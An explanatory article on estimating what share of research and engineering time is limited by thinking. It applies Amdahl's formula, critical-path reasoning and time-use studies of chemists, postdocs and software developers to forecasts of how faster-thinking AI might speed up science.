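# Measuring how much of research and engineering work is limited by thinking

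## What a thinking-limited share is

Research and engineering projects take time partly because people have to think and partly because physical processes are slow. Thinking includes planning an experiment, reading earlier papers and working out what a result means. Faster thinking doesn't directly speed up cell division, the heating of a furnace, the delivery of a part or a month-long durability test. Interest in how much time each kind of work takes has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), since many people now expect machines that think much faster than researchers do. Forecasting how such machines would affect science requires estimating how much sooner a given project would finish if thinking became, say, ten times faster.

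A project's thinking-limited share is the fraction of its elapsed time that would disappear if all thinking were instantaneous and nothing else changed. Some writers call it the thought-bound or cognition-limited share. Elapsed time is calendar time from start to finish, including nights, weekends and waiting. World-limited time is the part of elapsed time set by physical, biological or machine processes, which faster thinking does not directly shorten.

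### A ten-day experiment

Suppose a biologist wants to know how changing one gene affects a line of cells. She needs 2 days for planning and analysis and 1 day at the bench, and the cells need 7 days to grow. Her cycle time, meaning the time from deciding on an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one, is 10 days.

Thinking takes up 2 of those 10 days, so its elapsed-time share, the fraction of the calendar duration spent on it, is 20%. Her time sheet shows that she worked on the experiment for only 3 days and spent 2 of them thinking, so the working-time share of thinking, the fraction of her paid hours on the experiment that she spent thinking, is 67%. Both figures are correct, but they lead to very different forecasts.

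Suppose a fraction f of a job's duration runs s times faster while the rest goes on at its old pace. The rest still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the faster part now takes f/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The reasoning comes from Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM who argued that extra processors cannot speed up the parts of a calculation that must run in sequence. His paper does not give the formula or any other equation. If work that takes a fraction f of a project's time is done s times faster, it then takes f/s of the project's original time. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the project's speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). This limit is the speedup ceiling, the factor by which the project would shorten if that work took no time.

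For the biologist, f is 0.2 when measured by calendar time. Thinking ten times faster cuts her 2 days of thinking to 0.2 and the cycle from 10 days to 8.2, a speedup of about 1.22. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the cycle to 8.02 days, and the speedup can't exceed 1.25 however fast she thinks. Someone who took f from her time sheet would instead forecast a speedup of 2.5 from tenfold faster thinking, and a ceiling of 3. A speedup of 2.5 would mean a 4-day cycle, which is impossible because the cells alone need 7 days.

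The same arithmetic appears in several fields. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies it to chip design, where a tool that writes candidate circuit code 20 times faster speeds up the whole job only 1.235 times if writing the code was a fifth of the work. Wang offers the fifth as an illustration, not as a claim about real projects. In most published uses of the formula, the algebra is likewise sound but f is a guess. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could address about 90% of what holds up pure mathematics and perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, which limits the speedup to 10 times and about 1.4 times. He presents these percentages as an engineer's impressions.

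It also matters whether a result is stated as an increase in speed or a reduction in time, because the two percentages can differ widely. Duraisamy calculates that if 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, the whole gets done 65.5% faster. A 100-day project would then take about 60 days, or 40% less time.

The formula also gives the thinking-limited share that a predicted speedup would require. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI-enabled biology will fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. For faster thinking alone to produce that tenfold speedup, at least 90% of the time would have to be thinking-limited. The formula does not refute Amodei's prediction, because he was describing a whole field, in which the choice of projects could change as well. In Blekhman's own example, searching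 the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of its duration. That 5% is not the share for thinking in general, because it leaves out designing the experiment and interpreting the data.

The letter f can stand for any kind of work, so it helps to check which kind a source means. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same equation but treats thinking as the slow part. AI agents do the routine subtasks arbitrarily fast, and human judgement about the novel parts limits the overall speedup. If novel work were a tenth of the total, the speedup could be at most 10.

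### Why a time sheet misleads

Researchers rarely sit idle while cells grow. A parasite researcher answering the question *why does deuan have to keep changing projects* on I'm a Scientist thought it was good to have several projects because one of them will sometimes be waiting for something. The researcher was studying how a set of chemicals kills parasites while also engineering bacteria to make a parasite protein. In *Scientists*, an article on multitasking at the bench, Brouwer also reports getting more done by running experiments and other tasks in parallel.

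Suppose the biologist does the same and staggers three experiments, each with its own 10-day cycle. If every day counts as a working day, she is now busy for 9 days in every 10. Her time sheet lists 6 days of thinking and 3 at the bench, so thinking is still 67% of her working time. The time sheet omits the week of cell growth in each cycle because it requires no work from her. Staggering the experiments fills her waiting time, but each one still takes 10 days.

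The 67% is useful for estimating how much work one person can do. Each cycle takes the biologist 3 days of work now and would take 1.2 days if she thought ten times faster, so a fully occupied scientist could run 2.5 times as many cycles, provided that she has the incubators and enough experiments worth doing. A patient or a customer waiting for one particular experiment would still wait 8.2 days. Arguments about whether AI will "speed up science" often confuse output per person with the time one experiment takes, and a time sheet helps estimate only output per person.

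### Hours, duration and the finishing date

Someone who asks how much of a project is thinking may want to know thinking's share of the hours worked, its share of the project's duration, or how much sooner the project would end without it. The last two measures agree for the biologist's single experiment only because nothing in it overlaps. Thinking fills 20% of the calendar time, and instantaneous thinking would remove 20%.

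If she moves one day of thinking into the week of cell growth, by drafting the parts of the next protocol that do not depend on the coming result, the cycle drops to 9 days. Thinking occupies 2 of them, or 22%. But if thinking took no time, the bench day and the growth would still take 8 days, so the cycle would be only 1 day shorter. The thinking-limited share is therefore 1 day in 9, or 11%, which is half the share of days she spends thinking.

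| | All thinking done outside the wait | One day of thinking done during cell growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 10 days | 9 days |
| Working-time share of thinking | 67% | 67% |
| Elapsed-time share of thinking | 20% | 22% |
| Thinking-limited share | 20% | 11% |
| Speedup from tenfold faster thinking | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Speedup ceiling | 1.25 | 1.125 |

Profilers measure where a program spends its running time, but even an accurate profile can mislead programmers about which code to speed up. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) shows this with a small program in which two functions run at the same time, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. A profiler assigns roughly half the running time to each. Deleting the slower function speeds the program up by at most 4.5%, because the other one still has to finish, and deleting the faster one gains nothing. The paper also gives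 the example of a loading animation, whose code runs for as long as the download does. Making that code more efficient won't make the file arrive sooner.

The profiling tool Coz tests the effect directly. It mimics a speedup of one line of code by pausing everything else running at the same time, then measures the effect on the whole program. Nobody can pause the rest of a laboratory, so a person measuring a research project has to work out from records which tasks overlapped. This means finding the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. Speeding up work off that path doesn't change the finishing date. In Wang's hardware example, a faster code generator saves no time if its output was already waiting for a compulsory review or a booked slot on a tool.

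Waiting for people makes the accounting harder still. Engineers distinguish touch time, when someone is working on a job, from queue time, when the job is waiting for a person, a machine or a decision. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, recalls developing catheters that measure blood oxygen. He spent a day designing an experiment, an hour running it in a fluid bath and another day analysing it. With 8-hour days, thinking took 16 of the 17 hours, a share of 94% and a ceiling of 17. But he often lost another day looking for his boss to discuss the results. If that day is counted, thinking took 16 of 25 hours, a share of 64%, and the ceiling drops to about 2.8.

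Queue time also makes published figures hard to interpret. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, model a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Making the cognitive part 100 times faster cuts the project to about 12 months, roughly a threefold speedup. The eight senior researchers they surveyed estimated that cognitive tasks take 73% of their own projects' time, which would imply a maximum speedup of about 3.7 times. However, the paper classes everything except carrying out the experiment as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. It also cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another that put a reviewer's work at about six hours per review. Faster reading would save the six hours, but the 17 weeks would shrink only if the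 queue did. The queue might shrink somewhat, because reviewers are partly busy with other thinking, and the definition makes everyone's thinking instantaneous. A survey can't show how large that effect is, so the 73% is better treated as a share of elapsed time that includes a good deal of queueing.

One can also ask people how much sooner a project would have ended, instead of asking for shares. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five AI researchers to recall a substantial project of their own and imagine that 30 digital copies of each colleague, each thinking 30 times faster, had done it, with computing power for experiments growing as before. One said it would have gone 50% faster, another 2 to 10 times, a third 8 to 11 times as a conservative guess, and a fourth 10 times; the fifth gave no figure. If one ignores the extra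 copies and puts a 30-fold gain in thinking speed into the formula, these answers imply thinking-limited shares from about a third to over 90%. Differences between the projects account for some of the spread, but the answers are also guesses about a hypothetical case, from five people the interviewers found through their own contacts.

### What the definition holds fixed

There are two good objections to the clause "and nothing else changed". *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) raised one of them for computers. On a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gustafson's group recorded speedups above 1,000 on three physics programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was strictly sequential. Amdahl's formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The speedups were larger because users who get a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, and the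 sequential part hardly grows with the problem. Similarly, a biologist who thinks ten times faster might still spend her 2 days thinking, but do the equivalent of 20 days' thought in them. Her cycle would still last 10 days, and her experiments might be much better.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* raises the other objection, that very fast thinkers would notice they were waiting for experiments and would work to shorten the wait. Sometimes they could build a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is true, and skip the tests. This objection is fair, and it limits what a thinking-limited share can predict. The share describes a particular project as people actually ran it, with its experiments and methods fixed, so it is a baseline for discussing redesign but a poor forecast for a world where projects have been widely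 redesigned.

The share also changes as soon as anyone uses it to speed up the work. Once the biologist thinks ten times faster, thinking takes 0.2 days out of 8.2, or about 2%, and a second tenfold improvement saves almost no time. Hebenstreit and colleagues find the same shift in their modelled project, where 3 months of unavoidable biological waiting make up 8% of the original 36 months but 83% of the project after both thinking and laboratory work speed up. A measured share therefore needs a date and a description of the tools in use.

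### The order of work

A measurer who wants a defensible share for a real project goes through these steps:

1. Fix the project and its boundaries. Wang's advice for hardware is to state whether the clock includes set-up, queueing and human review, and it holds equally well for a laboratory.
2. Record how the people involved spend their working hours. For the biologist this yields the 3 days of work.
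3. Decide which of those activities count as thinking, which gives the working-time share of 67%.
4. Follow individual pieces of work, such as a sample, a design or a manuscript, and time their waits. This recovers the 7 days that the time sheet lost and gives the elapsed-time share.
5. Map which tasks depend on which and find the critical path, so that thinking done during a wait no longer counts as a saving.
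6. Count the serial depth, the number of experiments in the longest chain in which each had to wait for the result before it. A project five experiments deep contains at least five rounds of cell growth, however many people work on it.
7. Compare the estimate with a case in which one kind of work really did change speed.
8. Ask how far extra thinking could stand in for experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and it is where the objection about redesigning the experiments becomes something that one can try to measure.

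## Recording how scientists and engineers spend their working hours

The biologist with her 2 days of thinking and 1 day at the bench is made up. On a real project, someone has to find out how people spent their time, and official statistics help very little. National time-use surveys ask people to account for 24 hours in a diary, but the example page in the Australian diary encourages them to write only "working" for time at their jobs, and the standard European diary is nearly the same. Bittman (2016), in *Looking into the Black Box of Employment*, suggests that statisticians may have wanted to avoid an old dispute. In the early twentieth century managers timed factory work to speed it up, workers resented it, and the US House of Representatives eventually banned stopwatches from factories. A detailed record is also tedious to keep, and an honest one could get the worker into trouble.

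Researchers who want more detail have mostly had observers check what people are doing at random moments, asked people to log their day as it happens, asked them afterwards what they did, or used software to record their computer activity.

### What each method misses

Recall surveys, which ask people afterwards how they spent their time, are cheap enough to reach thousands of scientists and engineers, but the answers can be far off. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) cites a study that monitored thousands of programmers through their editing software. The programmers spent about a quarter of their time writing tests for their code but believed they spent half, even though writing tests has a much clearer boundary than thinking does.

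A diary kept during the day depends less on memory, but nobody checks the entries. Keeping one takes effort, so few people will do it for long, and those who do may not be typical.

Observing people at random moments avoids relying on their memory. If a chemist spends 6% of his time on some activity, an observer who makes enough visits will find him doing it on about 6% of them. But observers can record only what they can see, and much thinking is invisible.

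Bittman's method combines sampling at random moments with a diary. A phone app alerts each person three times a day for two or three weeks. At each alert, the person records the previous hour in six-minute blocks, which usually takes less than 90 seconds. Nobody records enough for an employer to judge them individually, but the combined records describe a typical day in the occupation.

Computer logs need almost no effort from anyone and are accurate to within seconds. But they record only what happens on the computer, so a conversation in the corridor, an hour at the bench and a walk spent working out a problem all appear as idle time.

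### Industrial chemists in 1957

Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, used observers on a large scale. The US National Science Foundation sponsored their work at the Case Institute of Technology to study how scientific information could circulate better. They did not expect to find an acceptable measure of scientific productivity in the time they had, so they looked for ways to free up research time instead. To do that, they first had to find out how chemists spent their time.

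They drew names from the American Chemical Society's membership list in a sample of US metropolitan areas and approached those people's employers, keeping only units with at least five chemists. Four companies refused. The full study covered about 1,500 chemists and produced roughly 25,000 observations. The published results leave out the university groups and cover 1,305 chemists in industry, in 50 groups of 5 to 111 people, with about 18,000 observations.

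Each group had a local observer, usually a chemist from the group. For nine consecutive working days, the observer made one round each morning and one each afternoon, at times the researchers had picked in advance. On each round, the observer marked one of eight categories for what each chemist was doing when first seen. If a chemist was reading, writing or talking about science, the observer also filled in a second form on who was involved and what medium they used. If the observer could neither find a chemist nor learn what he was doing, the observer marked him "out of area", and the percentages exclude these marks.

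| Activity | Lowest group | Average | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication | 15.7% | 33.4% | 61.4% |
| Equipment use | 0.0% | 23.4% | 70.1% |
| Business communication | 0.8% | 10.4% | 40.0% |
| Personal and social | 0.0% | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| Data treatment | 0.0% | 6.4% | 31.6% |
| Equipment set-up | 0.0% | 6.2% | 25.9% |
| Thinking or planning alone | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0% | 4.4% | 13.6% |

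The two kinds of communication took 44% of the chemists' time, and work with equipment and data took 36%. Halbert and Ackoff concluded that the popular picture of a man in a white coat pouring chemicals into test tubes was distorted.

The 6.0% for thinking is narrow because the observers' instructions limited that category to designing an experiment, sketching apparatus for the chemist's own use, working out an idea or "just sitting and thinking" about science. The observers counted reading an article or writing a report as scientific communication, even when a chemist did it alone, and moving these activities to thinking gives it a much larger share. The method probably also undercounts thinking in the narrow sense. A chemist who planned his next experiment while washing flasks was recorded as setting up equipment, and the observers worked only normal hours, so they missed any problem he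 solved at home in the evening.

Some of the other likely biases are smaller than one might expect. Colleagues might have looked busier when the observer came in, but the forms carried no names, and the observers' instructions stressed that there was nothing wrong with personal and social activity. Observers might also have mistaken technical-sounding gossip for scientific communication. The researchers thought this unlikely, because most observers were chemists and each entry for scientific communication required a second form. If anything, the extra paperwork gave observers a reason to record too little of it. The researchers checked ten groups and found no trend in the results over the nine days, so the observers don't seem to have changed how they applied the categories.

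The missing observations are a bigger concern. Eighteen visits to 1,305 chemists should have produced 23,490 observations, but the percentages are based on about 18,000, so nearly a quarter are missing. Most are probably missing because the chemist was ill, on holiday (the fieldwork ran from July to October) or travelling for work. Business trips are likely to involve more talk and less equipment than ordinary days, so the table, which covers only time at the workplace, may understate how much of the job was communication.

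### How precise the 6% is

Any share that comes from a sample has some random error. If each of the 18,000 observations were an independent draw, the standard error of a share p, which is the typical size of its random error, would be

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94/18,000) ≈ 0.0018

or about 0.2 percentage points. The true share would then very probably lie within two standard errors of the estimate, between roughly 5.6% and 6.4%.

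The observations were not independent, however. The observer saw everyone in a group on the same round, so a single meeting could lead to a dozen chemists being recorded as communicating. Halbert and Ackoff tested for this in the same ten groups with a chi-square statistic, which here measures how much a group's mix of activities varied from one round to the next. If chemists acted independently, the statistic should average 85. It was higher in all ten groups, between 87 and 163, and in six of them the excess was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers concluded that chemists tended to do things in groups. Personal and social time, which would include coffee breaks, consistently contributed a lot to the excess.

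The ten values average about 119, which is 1.4 times the value expected under independence. The standard error grows roughly with the square root of that ratio, so it rises by about a fifth, to a little over 0.2 points. The correction for solitary thinking may be smaller, because people don't usually do it in meetings.

The differences between groups matter much more for generalising to other chemists. Observations from one group share the same employer, projects and habits, so a hundred more from that group would add no information about the others. Suppose the 50 groups' shares for thinking had a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess but compatible with their range of 0% to 25.6%. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error of their average would be 5/√50, or about 0.7 points, and the plausible range would be about 4.6% to 7.4%. The 18,000 observations would then give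 only about as much precision as 1,100 independent ones.

The range also needs care because it gives the extremes over 100 half-groups, which the researchers made by splitting each group's rounds into an early and a late half. Nine visits to a group of five chemists give at most 45 observations. Even if that group spent exactly 6% of its time thinking alone, an observer would have about a 6% chance of never seeing anyone do so. A few zeros are therefore to be expected. Chance can't easily explain a half-group at 25.6%, which must reflect a real difference in the work or in how the observer classified it.

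The same arithmetic helps in planning a new study. Someone who expects thinking to take up about 20% of a team's time and wants a standard error of 1 percentage point needs 1,600 independent observations. Observing a team of ten twice a day would take 80 working days, and clustering would make it longer. More visits would not correct a bias, such as observers missing thinking that happens while the hands are busy.

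### Seniority

In 2025 Statistics Norway asked all academic staff at the country's universities and colleges how they had divided their working time over the academic year. Gunnes and Wendt (2025) report the results in *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average"). The survey went to 26,141 people, 43% responded, and the analysis covers 11,045 of the respondents. They gave the percentage of their working time they had spent on research and development (R&D), applications for research funding, supervision, teaching, administration, dissemination and a few smaller categories.

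Professors spent 29% of their time on R&D and another 8% on funding applications. They reported working 46 to 47 hours a week, compared with the standard 37.5, so they spent about 13 hours a week on R&D. Research fellows, who are employed to work towards a doctorate, spent 68% of their time on R&D. Lecturers spent 58% of theirs on teaching.

With so many answers, random error is small for the large groups of staff, but the answers depend on memory. Respondents had to sum up a whole year in percentages, and some told the researchers this was hard because they worked so far beyond a normal week that they wanted to enter more than 100%. More than half of those invited did not answer, and the busiest people may have been among them. The survey also treats R&D as a single category, so it doesn't show how much of that time went to thinking. A fellow who spent their research time at a microscope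 and another who spent it on proofs could both truthfully answer 68%.

A 2016 jobs survey by the journal *Nature* also found that older researchers spent a smaller share of their time on research, according to Chemistry World. The average was 38%, but researchers under 35 spent more than 50% and those aged 45 or over spent less than 30%.

Differences between age groups could come from differences between generations, but two biologists have measured how their own working hours changed. For *Days in the Life of a Postdoc* (Granato and Ziegenhain, 2022), they logged every working minute in a phone app during their first year as postdocs, which are temporary research posts after the doctorate. Granato, who studied microbes in Oxford, logged 58 days and Ziegenhain, who worked on the genomics of single cells in Stockholm, logged 37, using the same 12 categories. About four years later, Granato,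 Ziegenhain and the plant ecologist Sofia van Moorsel logged their time for 42, 30 and 12 weeks respectively. *Days in the Life of a Senior Postdoc* (Granato, van Moorsel and Ziegenhain, 2024) reports that laboratory work fell from 25% to about 18% of Granato's time and from 32% to 27% of Ziegenhain's. Ziegenhain became a junior group leader during this period, and the share of his time spent in meetings roughly quadrupled.

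The first pair of logs also shows how much two people at the same career stage can differ. Ziegenhain spent 32% of his time on data analysis and Granato spent 8%. She spent 16% on writing and he spent 3%, partly because she was writing up a paper at the time. She also logged about three times as much "thinking and planning" as he did. Both did laboratory work in temporary biology jobs, so studying only one of them would have given a very different picture of what a postdoc does, depending on which one was picked.

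Only the longer logs showed that all three biologists alternated between periods of intensive laboratory work, lasting from a few weeks to several months, and periods with little or none. A six-week diary can easily fall within one phase. The safest way to record a project is to log it from beginning to end, or at least to sample days from every phase.

### Employers and category lists

Researchers have recorded the working days of software developers in more detail than those of any other engineers, since much of a developer's work happens on a computer. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed a monitoring program on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, for an average of 11 working days each. The program noted the active window every 10 seconds and recorded the time of each click and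 keystroke. About once an hour it also prompted developers to report what they had been doing, which helped the researchers label time away from the keyboard.

Coding, which included reading and navigating code as well as writing it, took 21.0% of the recorded time. Email took 14.5%, work-related browsing 11.4%, planned meetings 6.5% and informal ones 3.4%. Another 12.0% went to sessions on remote computers, where the researchers couldn't tell what the developers were doing.

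The gaps in the log matter more than this unexplained 12%. The developers' days averaged 8.4 hours from first input to last, but they used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of those hours. They also paused for about four minutes at a time, two or three times an hour. Meyer and colleagues assumed that most of these pauses were interruptions or coffee breaks, but they also cite a study that found developers often spend such pauses in the editor working out what a program does. These pauses are probably the most interesting part of the day for a study of thinking, and a computer log doesn't show what developers do during them. The hourly questions accounted for some of the missing time, but only when the developer mentioned a meeting or a break.

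Time use varied by employer even in this small sample. Two developers from the same company spent less than a minute a day on email, while the other participants averaged 74 minutes. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) makes a larger comparison, between its own sample and the typical working day at Microsoft reported in *Today was a Good Day*, a study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues based on 5,971 self-reports. Coding took 18.1% of working time in the 2021 sample and 17% at Microsoft, while meetings took 8.5% and 15%. Some of the gap in meetings may come from the pandemic or from differences in how the two studies asked their questions, so one can't attribute all of it to the employer.

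The list of categories affects the results more than seniority or employer does. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in the United States and India how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five working days. Of the 6,000 people they invited, 484 answered, during a company-wide push on security. The largest shares were about 12% for communication and meetings, 11% for coding, 9% for debugging, 6% for designing systems and 5% for reviewing code. These add up to only 43%, so the other eleven activities would have to average more than 5% each to fill the week, which is impossible if each was smaller than these five. The figures are therefore probably medians, which need not add up to 100%, and adding several of them to estimate a share for "thinking" will give too low a number.

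Surveys of working time record fewer hours of coding when they list debugging, testing and design separately. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) brings together such surveys and shows how much the definition of coding can vary.

| Source | Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding, as one of 16 activities | about 11% |
| *Knowledge Activation* | Active coding, in surveys with detailed lists | 11–16% |
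| Meyer and colleagues | Reading, editing and navigating code, from computer logs | 21.0% |
| *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* | Understanding existing programs, from a field study it cites | 58% |
| *Knowledge Activation* | Coding that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) | over 60% |

Developers at different companies differ, but probably not by a factor of five, so most of the spread between 11% and 60% must come from what the researchers decided to count. The 58% for understanding programs is especially relevant to thinking, because developers in that study often worked with web browsers and documents open, and another researcher could have counted that time as browsing or reading.

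Figures from logs also depend on definitions. The *Global Code Time Report*, which a vendor compiled from the code editors of more than 250,000 developers, puts median coding time at 52 minutes a day, counting only writing or editing code. It estimates another 41 minutes for reading code, reviewing changes and browsing documentation. The total of 93 minutes is close to the hour and a half a day that Meyer and colleagues logged under their wider definition, but the report's figure is a median and theirs is a mean, so the agreement may be partly luck.

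The examples on a time-use form can change what people report. Bittman notes that the Australian time-use diary gives minding a child as an example of something a person can do in the background. Australian adults report an average of 72 minutes a day of it. In 15 European countries whose guidelines mostly lack such an example, the averages run from 1 to 17 minutes. Differences in family life seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. Scientists would probably report more thinking on a form that gave "planning the next experiment while doing something else" as an example than on one that didn't.

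Engineers who design physical products present a mixture of these problems. Software could log the hours a mechanical designer spends in a drawing program, but it would miss time spent at the test rig, in the workshop and on the phone to suppliers. Random phone alerts would cover all of this work, provided that the categories separate thinking about a design from drawing it. An observer using the chemists' categories would have to guess whether a designer staring at a drawing was thinking or drawing.

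### Hours worked and weeks elapsed

None of these studies measured how long a project took. The 1957 observers recorded what each chemist was doing, so their table leaves out reactions that ran overnight or while he read a journal. They counted waiting only when a chemist had nothing else to do, and they put it under a miscellaneous heading with walking in the corridor and tidying a desk. That heading came to 4.4% in all. In Granato's field, bacterial cultures grow overnight or for periods of 24 hours, so she could do most of the bench work during the day. Her log includes the bench work but not the time the cultures spent growing.

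The most common sequence of activities that Meyer and colleagues found among developers was a quick switch from coding to email, which they relate to an earlier observation that developers make such switches while they wait for something. The log records the email, but it doesn't show whether the project was held up by a program compiling, a colleague's review or nothing at all. The Norwegian survey has even less detail about individual projects, because each respondent gave one set of percentages for a whole year's work.

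The speedup formula gives a ceiling of 1.06 from the chemists' 6% and about 2.4 from the 58% for understanding programs, but both ceilings are as meaningless as the one from the biologist's time sheet.

Observers and diary-keepers could make their records more useful by including a column, which the 1957 form lacked, for the project each moment belongs to. Adding up the entries would then give the working hours spent on each project and on each activity within it.

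## Deciding which activities count as thinking

Once a log shows how many hours went into each activity, the measurer has to decide which activities count as thinking. This decision can change the result far more than recording errors can. In the 1957 study of industrial chemists, the 6.0% figure for solitary thinking probably has a random error of less than a percentage point, but counting the chemists' other mental work as thinking raises the figure to 56.2%.

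### Re-sorting the chemists' table

The table below adds up Halbert and Ackoff's categories one at a time, starting with the narrowest. It splits scientific communication into written material, which they reported took 14.3% of the chemists' time, and talk, which by subtraction took 19.1%. The last column leaves out personal and miscellaneous time, since a measurer also has to decide whether coffee breaks belong in the total.

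| What counts as thinking | Share of all time | Share without personal and miscellaneous time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| The above and data treatment | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| The above and scientific reading and writing | 26.7% | 31.1% |
| The above and scientific talk | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| The above and business communication | 56.2% | 65.5% |

The first row shows how much time chemists spent thinking alone about a problem. The last row counts too much as thinking for most purposes because it includes business communication, and the observers were instructed to put conversations about prices, office space and holiday schedules in that category.

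The category names don't help much in choosing between the other rows. The observer recorded a chemist working out his own idea at a blackboard as thinking, but recorded him as engaged in scientific communication if he was checking whether a reaction in a published article would really happen, although he was doing much the same thing. These categories suited a study of how information circulates, but they don't separate thinking from other activities in the way a study of thinking needs.

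When Halbert presented the work at a conference, people disagreed about what the categories meant. According to the *Summary of Discussion*, one participant objected to using time for research as the criterion, arguing that the best policy would then be to abolish publications and information services and leave scientists in the laboratory. Halbert replied that scientific productivity was made up of all the activities in the study, including communication.

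### A test for each activity

For each activity, a coder (the person who sorts the entries) can ask whether people would finish it sooner if they thought faster but had the same article to read, the same samples to measure or the same report to write. A chemist who thought faster would finish designing an experiment sooner, but not washing flasks, even if he spent the whole time at the sink planning his next experiment.

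Computer work also has to be sorted into thinking and other activities. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a paper that draws on AI projects at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit science if AI outperformed people, at lower cost, in almost all the scientific work that needs only a computer. That category is useful for discussing what AI might take over, but it includes work that isn't thinking. For example, a week-long simulation needs only a computer, but it would still take a week if the scientist thought a thousand times faster.

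The two lines are closer together in software. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats all human effort in software engineering as cognitive, because "doing" there is mostly deciding. By the test, reading, writing and debugging code all count as thinking, while waiting for a program to compile does not. This is a reason to prefer developers' time logs that define coding broadly over those that count only typing.

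**Reading** mostly counts as thinking, because a reader who understood faster would finish sooner. Looking up a boiling point in a handbook is an exception, because much of the time is spent finding the page. The chemists spent 3.9% of their time reading for a specific use, which includes such look-ups, so excluding all of it would lower the total by less than 4 percentage points.

Talking is a bigger problem, because it took 19.1% of the chemists' time and the time saved depends on whether communication speeds up along with thinking. A colleague who reads out last week's results takes ten minutes however fast the listeners think. When people discuss why an experiment failed, faster thinkers would get through the pauses and false starts sooner, but they would still have to say the words. People who thought faster but spoke at the same speed would save only part of the time, while AI systems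 that exchange text would save nearly all of it. Anyone measuring this should state which case they assume. For the chemists, the choice decides whether the share of time limited by thinking is closer to 26.7% or 45.8%.

**Troubleshooting** at the bench combines thinking with repeated physical work. If a reaction produces nothing, a chemist might spend 20 minutes working out that the solvent was wet and 3 hours running the reaction again with dry solvent. Faster thinking could save only the 20 minutes, which is 10% of the total. If the log has a single entry for troubleshooting, the coder has to count all 200 minutes as thinking or none of them, and both are wrong. The log should separate deciding what to change from running the experiment again.

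A better thinker might have dried the solvent, but the test changes only the speed of thinking and keeps the experiments as they were. The difference between better and faster thinking can be large. One researcher in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey reported that 12 months of laboratory work on a project had gone into optimising the wrong thing. The test still counts those months as laboratory work, and the researcher wasn't sure that an AI with the same intellect and more speed would have helped.

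Coders are most likely to disagree about **judging what an instrument shows**. Part of calibrating a pH meter is waiting for the reading to settle, and thinking faster would not shorten that wait. But a biologist who looks through a microscope and decides whether each cell is healthy would finish sooner if she recognised the cells faster. Some coders will say that recognising a cell is seeing, not thinking. It makes sense to count it in a forecast about AI, because image-recognition software can speed up this step.

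Time spent with equipment includes some thinking. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of laboratory and field scientists, found that their hands-on work relied on tacit expertise and judging each situation as it arose, and that they used AI mainly at their desks. The chemists in the 1957 study spent 29.6% of their time with equipment. They probably made many of their judgements in that time while a liquid was flowing or a flask was heating, so thinking faster then would have saved no time. The observers recorded too little detail to show how much of this judgement held up the work.

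### Nine tasks in biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues classified whole stages of a project rather than individual activities. They divided biomedical research into nine tasks and counted only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. That task includes preparation, troubleshooting and looking after the equipment.

They then estimated how long a project would take with faster tools:

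total research time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Compressible time is the part that technology could shorten, and it includes laboratory work that robots could do. Non-compressible time covers biological processes such as cell growth and the progression of a tumour. For a future in which highly capable AI also runs the laboratory, Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed an acceleration factor of 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones. Their model project lasts 36 months, made up of 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of compressible laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting:

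24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project goes ten times faster, but with faster thinking alone it would still take about 12 months. Robots account for the other 8.6 months of savings.

The factors come from 16 publications that reported speedups for particular jobs, and few of those jobs resemble a whole project. In one, a chemistry robot that handled 16 samples at a time ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken 344 days, about 40 times as long. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that gains like this come mainly from running experiments in parallel and around the clock. A project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last would gain much less.

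To check the model against real projects, they asked each of their eight survey respondents about one study the respondent had led or coordinated, published in a journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. The projects lasted 36 to 118 months, with an average of 72. Each researcher divided the project's months among the nine tasks, and the 73% for cognitive work comes from these answers. The paper includes every researcher's answers, so anyone can reclassify them. The last column here applies the test from the previous section.

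| Task | Average months | Share of project | Would faster thinking end it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
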